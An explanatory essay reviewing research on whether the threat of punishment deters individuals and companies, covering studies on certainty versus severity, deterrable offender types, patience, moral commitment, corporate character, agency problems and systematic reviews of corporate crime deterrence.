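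Experiments on the question disagree. *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?* (Wright, Caspi and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1995 laboratory study in which Michael Block and Vernon Gerety had college students and prisoners make decisions about hypothetical price-fixing. The students responded more to the severity of the penalty and the prisoners more to its certainty, which fits Becker's theory if students dislike risk and prisoners like it. But according to Mungan and Klick, a 2012 experiment by Lana Friesen contradicted the usual view that certainty matters more. A study by Alex Piquero and Greg Pogarsky found that severity deterred impulsive students and certainty deterred less impulsive ones, roughly the opposite of what Block and Gerety's results would suggest.

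In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) agrees with Nagin that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and ranks its speed between them, but he stresses that all the effects tend to be weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He also reports an estimate that a risk has little effect on behaviour until people put it at around 30 percent. If that is right, p × f is a poor guide to deterrence at low probabilities, because raising the chance of a sanction from 2 to 4 percent would double the expected sanction but barely change behaviour.

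### Conformist, deterrable and incorrigible

Some people would not offend even if there were no penalty, and others would offend whatever the penalty. Pogarsky (2002), in *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, tried to estimate how many people belong to neither group. He asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and were deciding whether to drive home, and sorted them into three types. Acute conformists obey the law out of moral obligation. Deterrable students said they would be more likely to drive if there were no chance of getting caught. Incorrigible students said they were at least 50 percent likely to drive, and removing the chance of getting caught did not change their answer.

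According to the abstract, 21 percent of the students were conformist, 62 percent deterrable and 8 percent incorrigible, which adds up to only 91 percent. The 8 may be a mistake, because the abstract also has 38 percent of students seeming unresponsive to the threat, and subtracting the conformists from that leaves 17 percent incorrigible. On either figure, most students were deterrable. The incorrigible students had driven drunk most often.

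Pogarsky found that the certainty and severity of punishment reduced the intention to drive only among deterrable students. Wright and colleagues reply that this is hardly surprising, because he had defined his three types of student by how they responded to the threat. They add that the three types were equally impulsive on average. The types therefore describe how people respond to a threat but don't identify the trait that makes them respond.

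The types also don't seem to be fixed features of a person. *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types* (Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr, 2018) applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons, using scenarios about drunk driving, aggravated assault and commercial robbery. The felons showed little consistency from one crime to another, and the characteristics that predicted deterrability also varied by crime. Someone who is deterrable when it comes to robbing a shop could be incorrigible when it comes to a fight. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a person is deterrable from a particular act.

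### Patience and self-control

Scenario studies measure only what people say they would do. Nagin and Pogarsky (2003), in *An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, measured actual behaviour by giving 256 participants a quiz on which they could cheat to earn extra money. Fewer people cheated when detection was more certain, but a more severe penalty made no difference. People with a stronger present orientation cheated more, as did those prone to self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret things in one's own favour. These results don't show whether either trait changed how people responded to the threat of punishment. Present-oriented participants may have cheated more because they cared less about the penalty, or because the money tempted them more.

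To find out whether a trait affects deterrence itself, researchers have to compare how much different people change their behaviour when the threat changes. *For whom does deterrence affect behavior?* (Fine and van Rooij, 2017) made this comparison in a cheating experiment with 223 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Threats seemed to work better on people with more self-control, as the theory predicts.

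Better evidence that patience matters comes from an Australian drug court, which supervises offenders while they undergo treatment. *Value preference in forensic population*, a systematic review, summarises an experiment there in which 96 participants received intense supervision and 108 received the usual kind. Participants also chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Among those who tended to wait for the larger reward, people under intense supervision were less likely to use drugs than people under ordinary supervision. Intense supervision made no apparent difference for those who preferred the immediate reward. This would be expected if impatient people ignore later consequences, but intense supervision may also have helped patient participants in ways unrelated to punishment.

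The largest study links such choices to real crime. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, invited a random sample of Danes aged 18 and 19 to make decisions online for real money. In one task, participants could take 250 kroner (about $40) in eight weeks or leave some of it to earn interest for another eight. In another, they could invest part of their money in a lottery with a positive average return and a risk of a significant loss. The researchers then matched the choices of 2,254 men to official records of non-traffic offences committed between the ages of 15 and 20.

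About 8 percent of the most risk-averse men had a conviction, compared with about 18 percent of the most risk-tolerant. The gap was still about 8 percentage points after controls for school grades, self-control, family background and dozens of other characteristics. The gap between the most and least patient men was about 5 points. School grades were the strongest predictor, with risk tolerance roughly half as strong and impatience about a third as strong. With all the controls, risk tolerance also predicted offences committed after the experiment, at ages 19 and 20, but impatience no longer did so significantly.

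Risk tolerance and impatience predicted property crime but did not significantly predict violent, drug or sexual offences. Self-control showed the reverse pattern. Epper and colleagues therefore suggest that rational choice models may be most useful for crimes such as white-collar crime, where people have time to consider costs and benefits. They did not study white-collar offenders specifically, so they are extrapolating from young men's property offences.

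Other studies of discounting have mixed results. *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 518 offenders in China with 636 non-offenders and found that the offenders discounted delayed rewards more steeply and were less sensitive to punishment. But *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* found that discounting did not predict criminal behaviour in a male sample, and cites two earlier studies that found no difference in discounting between delinquents and others.

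Epper and colleagues conclude that the people most prone to crime are also the least responsive to stricter enforcement. They derive this from a model and did not test it. They assume that men who tolerate risk and care little about the future offend more because the threat of punishment matters less to them. If so, increasing the threat should also have less effect on them.

### Do crime-prone people respond less?

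Wright and colleagues tested this directly and found the opposite. They used a long-running study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and trained observers rated the participants' self-control from the age of three. At 18 and 21, participants estimated how many times they would get caught if they committed a crime such as shoplifting, burglary or car theft on ten different days. At 26, they reported which of 48 kinds of offence they had committed in the past year.

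Expecting to get caught was most strongly associated with less crime among people with the least self-control. For people who had less self-control in adolescence than 90% of the sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived risk of getting caught was associated with 0.87 fewer kinds of crime. The figure was 0.55 at the median and 0.13 among people with very high self-control, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fear of social sanctions, such as losing friends' respect or a chance of a job, showed the same pattern, which held in 22 of 24 checks with other statistical models.

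The contrast was even clearer when Wright and colleagues grouped people by how criminal they considered themselves. In the quarter who considered themselves most criminal, those who thought they were least likely to get caught averaged 7.5 kinds of crime, compared with 3.9 for those who thought they were most likely to get caught. In the quarter who considered themselves least criminal, the averages were 1.2 and 1.1. The drop was 48 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second, so the second group's having fewer kinds of crime to give up doesn't fully explain the difference.

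Wright and colleagues explain the result by analogy with a restaurant that cuts the price of prime rib. It will sell more, but not to vegetarians. Similarly, a threat cannot deter people who were never going to offend. Impulsive people can therefore respond less to threats and still account for a larger total effect, because they are tempted far more often. In the expected-sanction model, a threat changes someone's decision only if the gain would make offending worthwhile without the threat but not with it.

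Interviews with offenders support both sides. Wright and colleagues cite a study of 113 robbers in California, more than half of whom had done no planning before their last crime, and another in which about two thirds of burglars in St. Louis avoided thinking about getting caught. These people had not weighed the punishment against the gain, so a heavier sentence could hardly have influenced their decision. Yet fear of returning to prison was one of the main reasons persistent thieves gave up crime. An offender who ignores the threat of punishment during a burglary may still take it seriously when deciding whether to keep offending.

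The Dunedin results don't refute the discounting model, because the survey covered the chance of getting caught and the reaction of friends, family and employers, but not the size of the legal penalty or how long it would take to arrive. A person might care a lot about likely disgrace next week and very little about a fine in five years. Nagin and Pogarsky did look at severity in an earlier study, which Wright and colleagues also describe. Among students considering drunk driving, severity had about four times as much effect on the strongly future-oriented as on the present-oriented, but the differences they tested were not statistically significant.

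The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who had already committed many crimes without getting caught may have learned that the risk was low and carried on for other reasons. Their low estimate of the risk would then be a result of their offending rather than a cause.

### Moral commitment

Someone who would never consider an act, like the vegetarian in the restaurant, may pay no attention to the threat of punishment for it. But many people feel bound by a rule and are still sometimes tempted to break it. In their cheating experiment, Fine and van Rooij found signs that threats had more influence on people who are more rule-oriented, or less willing to accept reasons for breaking rules. The same was true of people low in moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for conduct one would otherwise consider wrong. One possible explanation is that a threat reminds such people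 of a rule they already respect, while others see only the possible punishment. *Deterrability and Moral Judgment* (2021), a handbook chapter, reports similar findings about people who feel obliged to obey the law, but notes that this research is at an early stage.

A penalty can also weaken the moral motive. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. Once there was a fine, parents could regard lateness as a service they were paying for rather than an imposition on the teacher who had to stay behind. Tyler cites the paper as an example of how sanctions can undermine motives based on values.

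The expected-sanction model can include this effect by adding the moral discomfort of breaking a rule, m, to the expected fine. Someone then breaks the rule if the gain exceeds p × f + m. In an invented example, a parent values an extra half hour at $8 and would feel $10 worth of guilt about being late, so she arrives on time. The centre then introduces a $3 fine that is certain to be imposed, and her guilt falls to $2 because she is now paying. The fine and the guilt total $5, which is less than the $8 she gains, so she comes late. A $7 fine would have brought the total to $9 and kept her punctual. A fine is most likely to backfire when it is large enough to seem like a price but too small to deter by itself.

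Not every penalty weakens moral commitment. People can also learn from a sanction that others consider the conduct wrong. Tyler cites recent work suggesting that authorities can use force and keep their legitimacy (people's belief that they are entitled to obedience) if their procedures are fair. In one study, large numbers of police officers trained in fair treatment patrolled high-crime areas. Crime fell, and the police gained legitimacy. Tyler argues that legitimacy generally influences compliance more than the threat of punishment does.

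### Students, offenders and small stakes

The cheating experiments are the best evidence that the certainty of punishment changes behaviour, because the researchers could vary the threat themselves. But the participants risked little more than a small payment. The lack of an effect of severity over such a narrow range is weak evidence that people would ignore the difference between a $10,000 fine and bankruptcy.

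Impatience is especially hard to study in university students. Wright and colleagues point out that getting into university takes perseverance and some concern for the future, so a student sample probably contains few extremely impulsive people. They also suspect that some students boast when answering hypothetical questions, claiming they would break the law whatever the risk when they would actually be more careful. Such boasting would make crime-prone people seem harder to deter than they are.

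The Danish and New Zealand studies avoid these problems by following broader groups and recording real conduct, but researchers cannot assign people to be patient or impatient. Epper and colleagues controlled for many characteristics but could not rule out the influence of others. They also counted convictions, so risk-tolerant men might appear more criminal partly because they get caught more often. Wright and colleagues used self-reports, which avoid that error but depend on honest answers.

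The results for drunk driving, theft and quiz cheating are also hard to extend to other acts, because deterrability varied so much from crime to crime among the felons Bouffard and colleagues studied. Almost all the participants were deciding alone about something they would do themselves and be punished for personally, which is seldom true of decisions in a company.

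## Do these traits carry over from people to companies?

Writers on corporate crime have long presumed that companies are among the easiest offenders to deter. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* (Yeager, 2016) gives the usual reasons. A company exists to raise its profits and cut its costs, so it should respond to a likely fine as it would to any other cost. Its executives also have high incomes, status and reputations to lose, which should make them especially afraid of punishment.

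Yeager agrees that companies pay attention to risks and rewards, but he thinks they are less sensitive to legal threats than this reasoning implies. He credits the legal scholar Christopher Stone with observing in 1975 that individual consciences often have little influence in a complex organisation, so the law has to do more to prevent harm than it does with ordinary crime. Ironically, the same complexity makes it harder for the law to do so.

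Moore (1987), in *Taming the Giant Corporation?*, argued that people who trust deterrence have an unrealistic view of how companies make decisions and are too optimistic about what the legal system can achieve by punishing them. Moore also warned that the side effects of heavier sanctions could harm more people, and preferred controls that change how a company works internally, such as rehabilitation. Korkka-Knuts (2022), in *Behaviourally informed approach to corporate criminal law*, reports that most studies have found that formal sanctions deter corporate crime either weakly and only under certain conditions, or not at all.

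None of this rules out a link between the traits that make people deterrable and how companies behave. A company could act like an impatient or cautious person because its managers are impatient or cautious, because the organisation has lasting dispositions of its own, or because its targets and pay lead whoever works there to act that way.

### Managers' own traits

Reaching a senior post usually takes years of work, so few executives are likely to be very impulsive. Simpson and Piquero (2002), in *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime*, tested whether self-control still made a difference within this group. They described corporate offences to managers and managers-in-training and asked the respondents whether they would commit them. Signs of low self-control in the respondents' own behaviour did not predict their answers. Respondents were more willing to offend if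 a supervisor ordered it or if the company would gain on its competitors, and less willing if the company had a working compliance programme or they thought the act highly immoral.

A trait cannot predict much in a group whose members barely differ in it, so self-control may still matter in the wider population. But that is also a reason not to apply the Danish and New Zealand findings to executives. The most self-controlled people in Dunedin hardly responded to threats, apparently because they felt little temptation. In a company, an order from above or a rival's lead can tempt such people in ways that private life does not.

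Moral commitment seems to carry over better. In 1996 Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson reported a scenario study of four kinds of corporate crime. When respondents had strong moral objections to an act, its risks and benefits made almost no difference to their answers. When their objections were weak, the threat of legal and social sanctions deterred them, and the company's circumstances also affected their answers. This split resembles Pogarsky's division of students into conformist and deterrable types.

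In a later, more detailed study, *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013), Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues asked 161 people, most of them managers or executives, to imagine ignoring an order from an environmental regulator or releasing a toxic substance into a local waterway. They randomly varied the details, including the company's finances and whether a superior had asked for the offence. In about 70 percent of the 237 responses, the respondent said there was no chance they would act illegally.

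Respondents were more willing to offend when they expected it to benefit their careers. Each extra point of expected benefit on a scale from 0 to 10 raised the odds by about 26 percent, so someone who expected the greatest benefit had roughly ten times the odds of someone who expected none. People who found the idea thrilling were also more willing. Those who expected to lose their job, their prospects or their colleagues' respect if the company found out were less willing.

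These answers may not predict conduct. Only two of the 48 manufacturers the researchers approached supplied usable responses, and about 12 percent of the people on a separate mailing list logged in to the survey. Respondents also rated the sanctions after stating how they would act, so some may have adjusted the ratings to justify their choice.

Another problem with asking managers to rate the chance of arrest is that they may never think about it otherwise. For *Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies*, Simpson (1992) interviewed 59 top and middle managers at three large American manufacturers. They generally did not think about deterrence when they faced ethical choices at work. They mentioned legal sanctions when considering embezzlement, bribery or employee theft, but not when considering offences committed for the company. A questionnaire could therefore prompt a calculation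 that managers would not make in their normal work.

*Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) found little evidence in company-level data that either punishment or cooperation deterred violations. Managers' answers to a scenario are therefore a poor guide to what their company will do.

Executives might well bring overconfidence into company decisions. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting*, studied 49 companies that had faced action from the US securities regulator over their accounts. About a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard of intent. In the others, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate. When later results fell short of that optimism, the company was more likely to have to misstate its earnings on purpose. Overconfident executives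 were more likely to start this sequence, but because the companies in the sample had all faced regulatory action, the study cannot show how often optimism ends in fraud.

An overconfident executive can be patient and risk-averse and still ignore the threat of liability, because he underestimates the probability of harm. In the earlier example, a month of testing cut the chance of a $1 billion payment from 3 to 1 percent, saving $20 million in expected liability. If the chief executive believes the chance is already 1 percent and that testing would only halve it, he sees a saving of just $5 million. The payment would have to be four times as large for him to see the full $20 million. If he is certain that the tests would find nothing, he sees no saving at all, and no increase in the payment will persuade him to wait.

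### Can a company have a character?

A group's decisions can differ from what its members' views would suggest. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit emphasize a puzzle about voting. Suppose the three directors of an AI developer agree that they should delay a launch only if the launch would probably cause harm and the company would then have to pay.

| Director | Would it probably cause harm? | Would the company have to pay? | Delay? |
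|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board launches by two votes to one if it votes on the launch date, but delays if it votes on the two questions and follows the answers. The directors' beliefs and attitudes to risk are the same in both cases, so whether the threat of liability changes the decision depends entirely on the board's procedure. List and Pettit argue that a group organised to keep its judgments consistent can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and aims that are not simply the sum of its members'.

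Accepting the point about procedure doesn't require deciding whether companies have beliefs, but a company would need to behave in a similar way over time to have a trait. Diamantis (2019), in *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character*, defines a character trait as a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and thinks companies have such tendencies just as people do. One of his examples is Apple's commitment to privacy. He says his definition needs only agents, acts and circumstances, all of which the law already recognises for companies, though he has some sympathy with people who doubt that a company can be an agent. By this definition, a present-oriented company would regularly neglect later costs, even as its managers and products changed.

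Some evidence suggests that companies have lasting dispositions. Simpson and her colleagues cite research suggesting that a good compliance culture can spread from a parent company to its plants, and that managers are more likely to break rules if they think their company tolerates it. But in their own study, respondents were no less willing to break rules when the scenario described a company whose decisions were usually guided by ethics. This may be because reading one sentence about a company's ethics influences people less than working there for years.

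*Clockwork Corporations* (Diamantis, 2018) bases a theory of punishment on corporate character. Diamantis argues that fines large enough to satisfy the usual theories of punishment can destroy a company, so prosecutors often settle for lenient deals. They became more cautious after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following its prosecution, which put tens of thousands of people out of work. Diamantis would abolish corporate fines and have judges order reforms that remove the structural causes of the crime. Although forcing a new personality on a person offends human dignity, he thinks companies have no such dignity.

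A company's response to penalties may be easier to change than a person's. No court can give an adult the self-control he lacked at age three, but a court could order a company to show its board the lawyers' estimate of liability before every launch. If the problem was that nobody with authority saw the estimate, the order would make the company easier to deter.

Caulfield and Laufer (2018), in *The Promise of Corporate Character Theory*, doubt that Diamantis has a new theory. They argue that if his reforms are justified because they prevent crime, his theory may only be a version of deterrence. If companies escape punishment by showing that an offence was out of character, he may have revived an old defence in which they blame rogue employees and point to their own diligence. They also object that there is no accepted way to measure corporate character. Prosecutors often ask companies to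 spend more on compliance without knowing whether the spending changes anything, and companies can use that spending as insurance against liability.

The lack of a way to measure a company's traits is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to predict how it will respond to a threat. If an observer calls a company reckless because it launched a product too early, its recklessness cannot explain the launch. The observer would need evidence from other decisions, preferably made under different managers, and would have to use it to predict something. Epper and colleagues could do this with young men because they measured patience with one task and then looked up convictions, but nobody has a comparable task for companies.

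### Targets that look like traits

A company may act as if it were impatient or fond of risk without having either disposition. In a 1987 article, the organisation theorists James March and Zur Shapira reviewed research on how managers think about risk. They concluded that managers pay little attention to estimates of probability, focus on critical performance targets and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Managers tend to think they can control a risk through skill, whereas a gambler has to wait for the result.

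A target can make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a manager has to bring in $100 million this year. A cautious plan is certain to bring in $95 million. A rushed plan has an even chance of bringing in $110 million or $60 million, an average of $85 million. If she cares only about reaching the target, she chooses the rushed plan, because the cautious one is sure to miss it.

A $20 million fine whenever the rushed plan goes wrong lowers the plan's average result to $75 million. The manager's chance of reaching the target is still 50 percent, so the fine doesn't change her choice. She looks like the risk-seeker in Becker's theory, although she might be very careful with her own savings. If the cautious plan would bring in $105 million next year, she will choose it.

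Researchers disagree about how often companies break the law because they are missing their targets. According to Simpson and her colleagues, some studies found more environmental violations among companies in financial difficulty, while others found no connection or found more offending by profitable or growing companies. In their own scenarios, it made almost no difference whether the imaginary company was in decline or losing ground to foreign rivals. Missing a target may therefore matter less than the example suggests, or managers may have to experience the pressure themselves before it affects them.

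There is better evidence that targets can make companies neglect the future. In 2005 the finance scholars John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives. Around 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's long-term value. Unlike the students in cheating experiments, these executives made such decisions for a living, although they too were describing what they would do.

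Safety testing also costs money now and may save money later. If $20 million of tests would save $30 million in expected liability three years from now, a company that discounts at 10 percent a year should pay for them, because the saving is worth about $22.5 million today. An executive who would miss an earnings target by spending the money may refuse, as though the company discounted at more than 14 percent. The same executive might approve the tests in a quarter when earnings were $20 million above the target. This apparent impatience changes with the quarter's earnings, while a person's discount rate is supposed to be more stable.

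Middle managers may feel the pressure most. Simpson and her colleagues cite research suggesting that senior managers often set goals without asking how anyone will reach them, and that people lower down tend to obey even illegal instructions. In their scenarios, respondents were slightly more willing to break the law when a supervisor asked them to, but the effect was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for other factors.

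### The agency problem

So far the manager has cared about her target instead of the company's profits. Economists call this conflict an agency problem, in which one person, the agent, makes decisions for others whose interests differ from hers.

Suppose a manager can take a shortcut that raises this year's profit by $50 million but carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty later. The expected penalty is $100 million, so the shareholders lose $50 million on average. The manager gets a $500,000 bonus for the higher profit and owns 0.1 percent of the company. Her shares gain $50,000 from the profit and lose $100,000 from the expected penalty, so with the bonus she is $450,000 better off on average.

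The company's penalty alone would deter her only if it exceeded $5.5 billion, and the company might be unable to pay even a much smaller one. Taking back her bonus whenever the authorities catch the company would not be enough either, since a 10 percent chance of losing $500,000 costs her only $50,000 on average. A founder with the same bonus and 20 percent of the shares would refuse the shortcut, because his shares would lose $10 million on average.

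The manager may also leave before the penalty arrives. If 15 percent of managers leave each year, 72 percent will still be there after two years and 44 percent after five. If leaving frees them from the consequences, a penalty on the company matters less to them the later it arrives, even if they are perfectly patient. In this example, turnover has the same effect as an annual discount rate of almost 18 percent.

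The threat of a $1 billion penalty makes stopping the shortcut worth $50 million to shareholders. They could, for example, pay the bonus only after the company has completed its tests. Liability can therefore deter a manager indirectly if the board knows about the risk and has enough control over her to change her incentives.

The law can also punish her personally. American environmental law, for example, lets the government prosecute responsible officers as well as their companies. If she is punished whenever the company is, a personal sanction has to cost her more than $4.5 million to outweigh her $450,000 gain. If investigators can prove her responsibility in only one in five such cases, it has to cost her more than $22.5 million. Few managers have that much money, so the judgment-proof problem applies to individuals too. Companies also commonly buy insurance that covers their directors'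 and officers' legal costs and settlements, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit but not the threat of prison.

### Punishing both the company and the individual

Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Battle for our Souls* that neither individual nor corporate liability is enough on its own. Punishing only individuals fails because governments seldom detect corporate crime without help, whereas companies can monitor their own staff. Punishing only companies leaves employees free to profit from an offence without fear of a sanction. Economists had already reached this conclusion by assuming that people act only in their own interest, weigh all the costs and benefits, and respond to the law only because of its sanctions. Arlen and Kornhauser reject those assumptions but still recommend both kinds of liability.

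Psychological research suggests that people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, even when they believe they are deliberating. They usually act in their own interest, but they also want to think of themselves as good, so they look for a way to do both. A law can deter them by expressing society's condemnation of an act, but only if they notice that the act is wrong when they are deciding.

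Much of this depends on the employer. *Deterring Corporate Crime*, by the law professors Arlen and Kornhauser, points out that employees gain from a crime committed for the company only if the company rewards them with pay, promotion or continued employment. Companies can also make the crime easier on the conscience by encouraging loyalty to a team whose members feel more real than distant victims, or by giving people so many urgent tasks that they have no time to reflect. When a group makes a harmful decision, each member tends to feel less guilt.

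Arlen and Kornhauser therefore want companies to answer for all their employees' misconduct, with sanctions that remove any profit from it. They would not excuse a company just because its compliance programme looked effective, since a single line manager could undermine it. Companies that reported offences and helped identify the offenders would get substantial rewards. The people responsible would have to face a serious risk of conviction.

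The rewards for self-reporting are difficult to set. In the shortcut example, a company that keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of $100 million. It will report the shortcut only if it would then pay less than that, but it must pay more than $50 million or the shortcut will still have been profitable. A payment of $80 million would satisfy both conditions. If the authorities had only a 4 percent chance of discovering the shortcut themselves, the expected penalty for silence would fall to $40 million, and no payment could satisfy both. A larger fine for silent companies would help, but only up to the amount they could pay. Governments therefore still need their own investigations alongside self-reporting.

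Some evidence supports the case for personal sanctions. The surveys that Simpson and her colleagues review show that managers expect worse consequences from sanctions on individuals than from sanctions on the company. In the group's own study, people who thought they were likely to suffer badly from an arrest or a personal lawsuit were less willing to offend. Korkka-Knuts, who is sceptical of deterrence in general, cites this as an exception to the mostly negative findings. This link appeared mainly among employees of the two manufacturers. In the more varied second sample, the fear of losing work or respect mattered more.

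Managers already face severe consequences when investigators identify them as responsible. Simpson and her colleagues cite a study of 788 companies that faced federal action over false financial statements between 1978 and 2006, in which 93 percent of the executives identified as responsible lost their jobs. That seems enough to deter most people, so the weak point in deterrence is probably the chance of being identified. A company rewarded for naming someone may also prefer to name a subordinate, although the sources cited here do not measure how often this happens.

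The evidence on compliance programmes is less favourable to Arlen and Kornhauser. They may be right that a programme on paper proves little. Respondents in Simpson's later study were slightly more willing to offend when the imaginary company had compulsory ethics training, but with so many comparisons, that could easily be chance. Working programmes did seem to help in her study with Piquero. A rule that gives no credit for them could discourage companies from spending money on something useful, unless companies are already rewarded through fewer offences and lower fines.

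None of these studies tested the full combination on real companies. Arlen and Kornhauser derive it from research on individuals and limit it to misconduct that employees commit knowingly or intentionally. Three quarters of the misstatements in Schrand and Zechman's sample began with optimism that might not have met that standard. If an executive sincerely believes a product is safe, a threat to punish deliberate wrongdoing will not make her test it longer, though she could still be liable for negligence.

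### Which inferences are sound?

The basic logic of deterrence applies to companies as well as people. A sanction can change a decision only if someone with influence over the decision expects to suffer and knows about the risk in time. One person can meet these conditions when acting alone, but in a company it may take several people, such as a lawyer who estimates the risk, a board that sees the estimate and a manager whose pay depends on whether the company is penalized. The total of the sanctions on a company's balance sheet is therefore a poor measure of how easily it can be deterred.

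Companies, too, can probably be deterred from some acts and not others. Bouffard and colleagues found this with felons, and the managers whom Simpson interviewed thought about legal sanctions for bribery but not for most offences that benefited their employer. A developer might carefully avoid accounting fraud, which its auditors look for every year, but hardly think about the liability created by a hurried safety test.

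Delay probably weakens deterrence in companies as it does in impatient people, but for different reasons. Managers leave, and their targets cover only a quarter or a year. So a regulator could speed up its fines without first finding out whether the executives are patient. The evidence about moral commitment and the fear of losing colleagues' respect also seems to apply to companies reasonably well. Managers respond to both in the scenario studies, though those studies measured only intentions.

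A chief executive's patience is not a safe guide to the company's. A patient executive may cut safety spending to meet an earnings target, and a cautious board may restrain a reckless one. Wright and colleagues disputed the finding that crime-prone people respond less to threats. Even if it holds for individuals, it gives no reason to think that a company with many past violations is hard to deter. Large companies employ more people who might break a rule, so a long record may partly reflect a company's size.

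The claim that certainty matters more than severity is especially hard to transfer from people to companies. If managers pay as little attention to probabilities as March and Shapira thought, they may overlook a rise in the chance of a fine from 2 to 4 percent but still notice the prospect of a ruinous loss. Shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies can be almost risk-neutral about a fine on one of them, while an executive has more reason to be risk-averse, with only one career to lose. By Becker's reasoning, a risk-averse executive might respond more to a harsher personal penalty than to a likelier one, even though shareholders would treat a larger fine on the company and a likelier one as equivalent. The scenario studies did not test this theoretical prediction because they combined certainty and severity into a single score.

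## Do penalties and inspections change how companies behave?

Scenario studies record what managers say they would do. Other researchers have compared the sanctions companies faced with how those companies behaved. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this research for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. The review defined corporate crime as any conduct by a company, or by employees acting for it, that the law forbids and can punish. This includes illegal pollution and missing safety signs as well as fraud.

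The reviewers searched 41 databases and other sources with 69 search terms. They accepted a study if it evaluated a legal or administrative measure, had some basis for comparison, reported on at least one kind of offence, and appeared in English before 2012. The 265 studies that qualified ranged from laboratory experiments to simple correlations in government records, and many did not report enough data to calculate an effect.

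They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions (such as fines and prosecutions), regulatory policy (mainly inspections and the agency's resources), non-punitive actions such as warning letters, and combinations of these. They also separated studies of individuals from studies of companies, and studies that compared companies at one time from studies that followed them over several years. They had too few results on warning letters to report an average.

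The table shows the company-level averages. A positive number means less offending where the measure was present or stronger. Differences are in standard deviations and compare companies that faced a measure with companies that did not. Correlations relate the amount of a measure, such as the number of inspections, to the amount of offending.

| Measure | Kind of result | Number of results | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
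|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference, one time | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, one time | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference, one time | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference, one time | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation, one time | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
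| Regulatory policy | Difference, over time | 2 | 0.48 | −0.39 to 1.35 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation, over time | 4 | −0.169 | −0.61 to 0.27 |
| Combined measures | Correlation, one time | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

None of the three averages for punitive sanctions is statistically distinguishable from zero. The ten correlations average 0.083, which would mean that punishment accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in offending. The five differences are so imprecise that sanctions might greatly reduce or greatly increase offending. These results therefore don't show whether penalties work.

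For regulatory policy, eight differences suggest a large deterrent effect, but 18 correlations suggest none. The Campbell review's summary wrongly says that no company-level effect of regulatory policy was significant. Across companies, individuals and regions, 16 of 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were significant, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

### Weaker designs and stronger effects

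Less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence. Studies without statistical controls found stronger effects of punitive sanctions than studies with controls. Older studies found stronger effects than newer ones in seven of the eight groups that Simpson and colleagues could compare. Non-experimental studies also found more deterrence than experiments, although the reviewers could check this only for studies of individuals. Self-reports usually showed more deterrence than official records.

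This pattern suggests that some of the apparent deterrence has other causes. But statistical controls can also remove part of a real effect. Simpson and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the prosecution that caused the damage. If so, a study that controls for reputation will underestimate the prosecution's deterrent effect.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates ways of preventing crime, labeled corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on the review. For regulatory policy, it cites the 18 correlations but not the eight differences that showed a large effect, and it leaves out combined measures. The reviewers called their basic findings inconclusive, which is a fairer description of the evidence.

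*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though this result varied with the type of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, alongside other measures.

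The 2014 review's result for combined measures is limited evidence on whether a regulator does better by combining punishment with advice, because the review put a study in this category when its data did not allow separate estimates for each measure. One example is a survey that added together people's estimates of the chance of prosecution and the chance of inspection. Such a survey might show that people who think prosecution and inspection are likely offend less, but it doesn't test the effect of adding advice to punishment.

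The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose definition of corporate crime the 2014 review had used, found the new conclusions credible within the limits of the data. But he disagreed with the call for more consistent measures of corporate crime (Braithwaite 2016, *In Search of Donald Campbell*). He argued that homicide researchers want to reduce the offence itself, but people who study breaches of safety law mainly want fewer deaths and injuries. Studies that link inspections to lower injury rates are therefore relevant even if they don't count offences. He also noted that good studies by government agencies often don't reach the academic literature.

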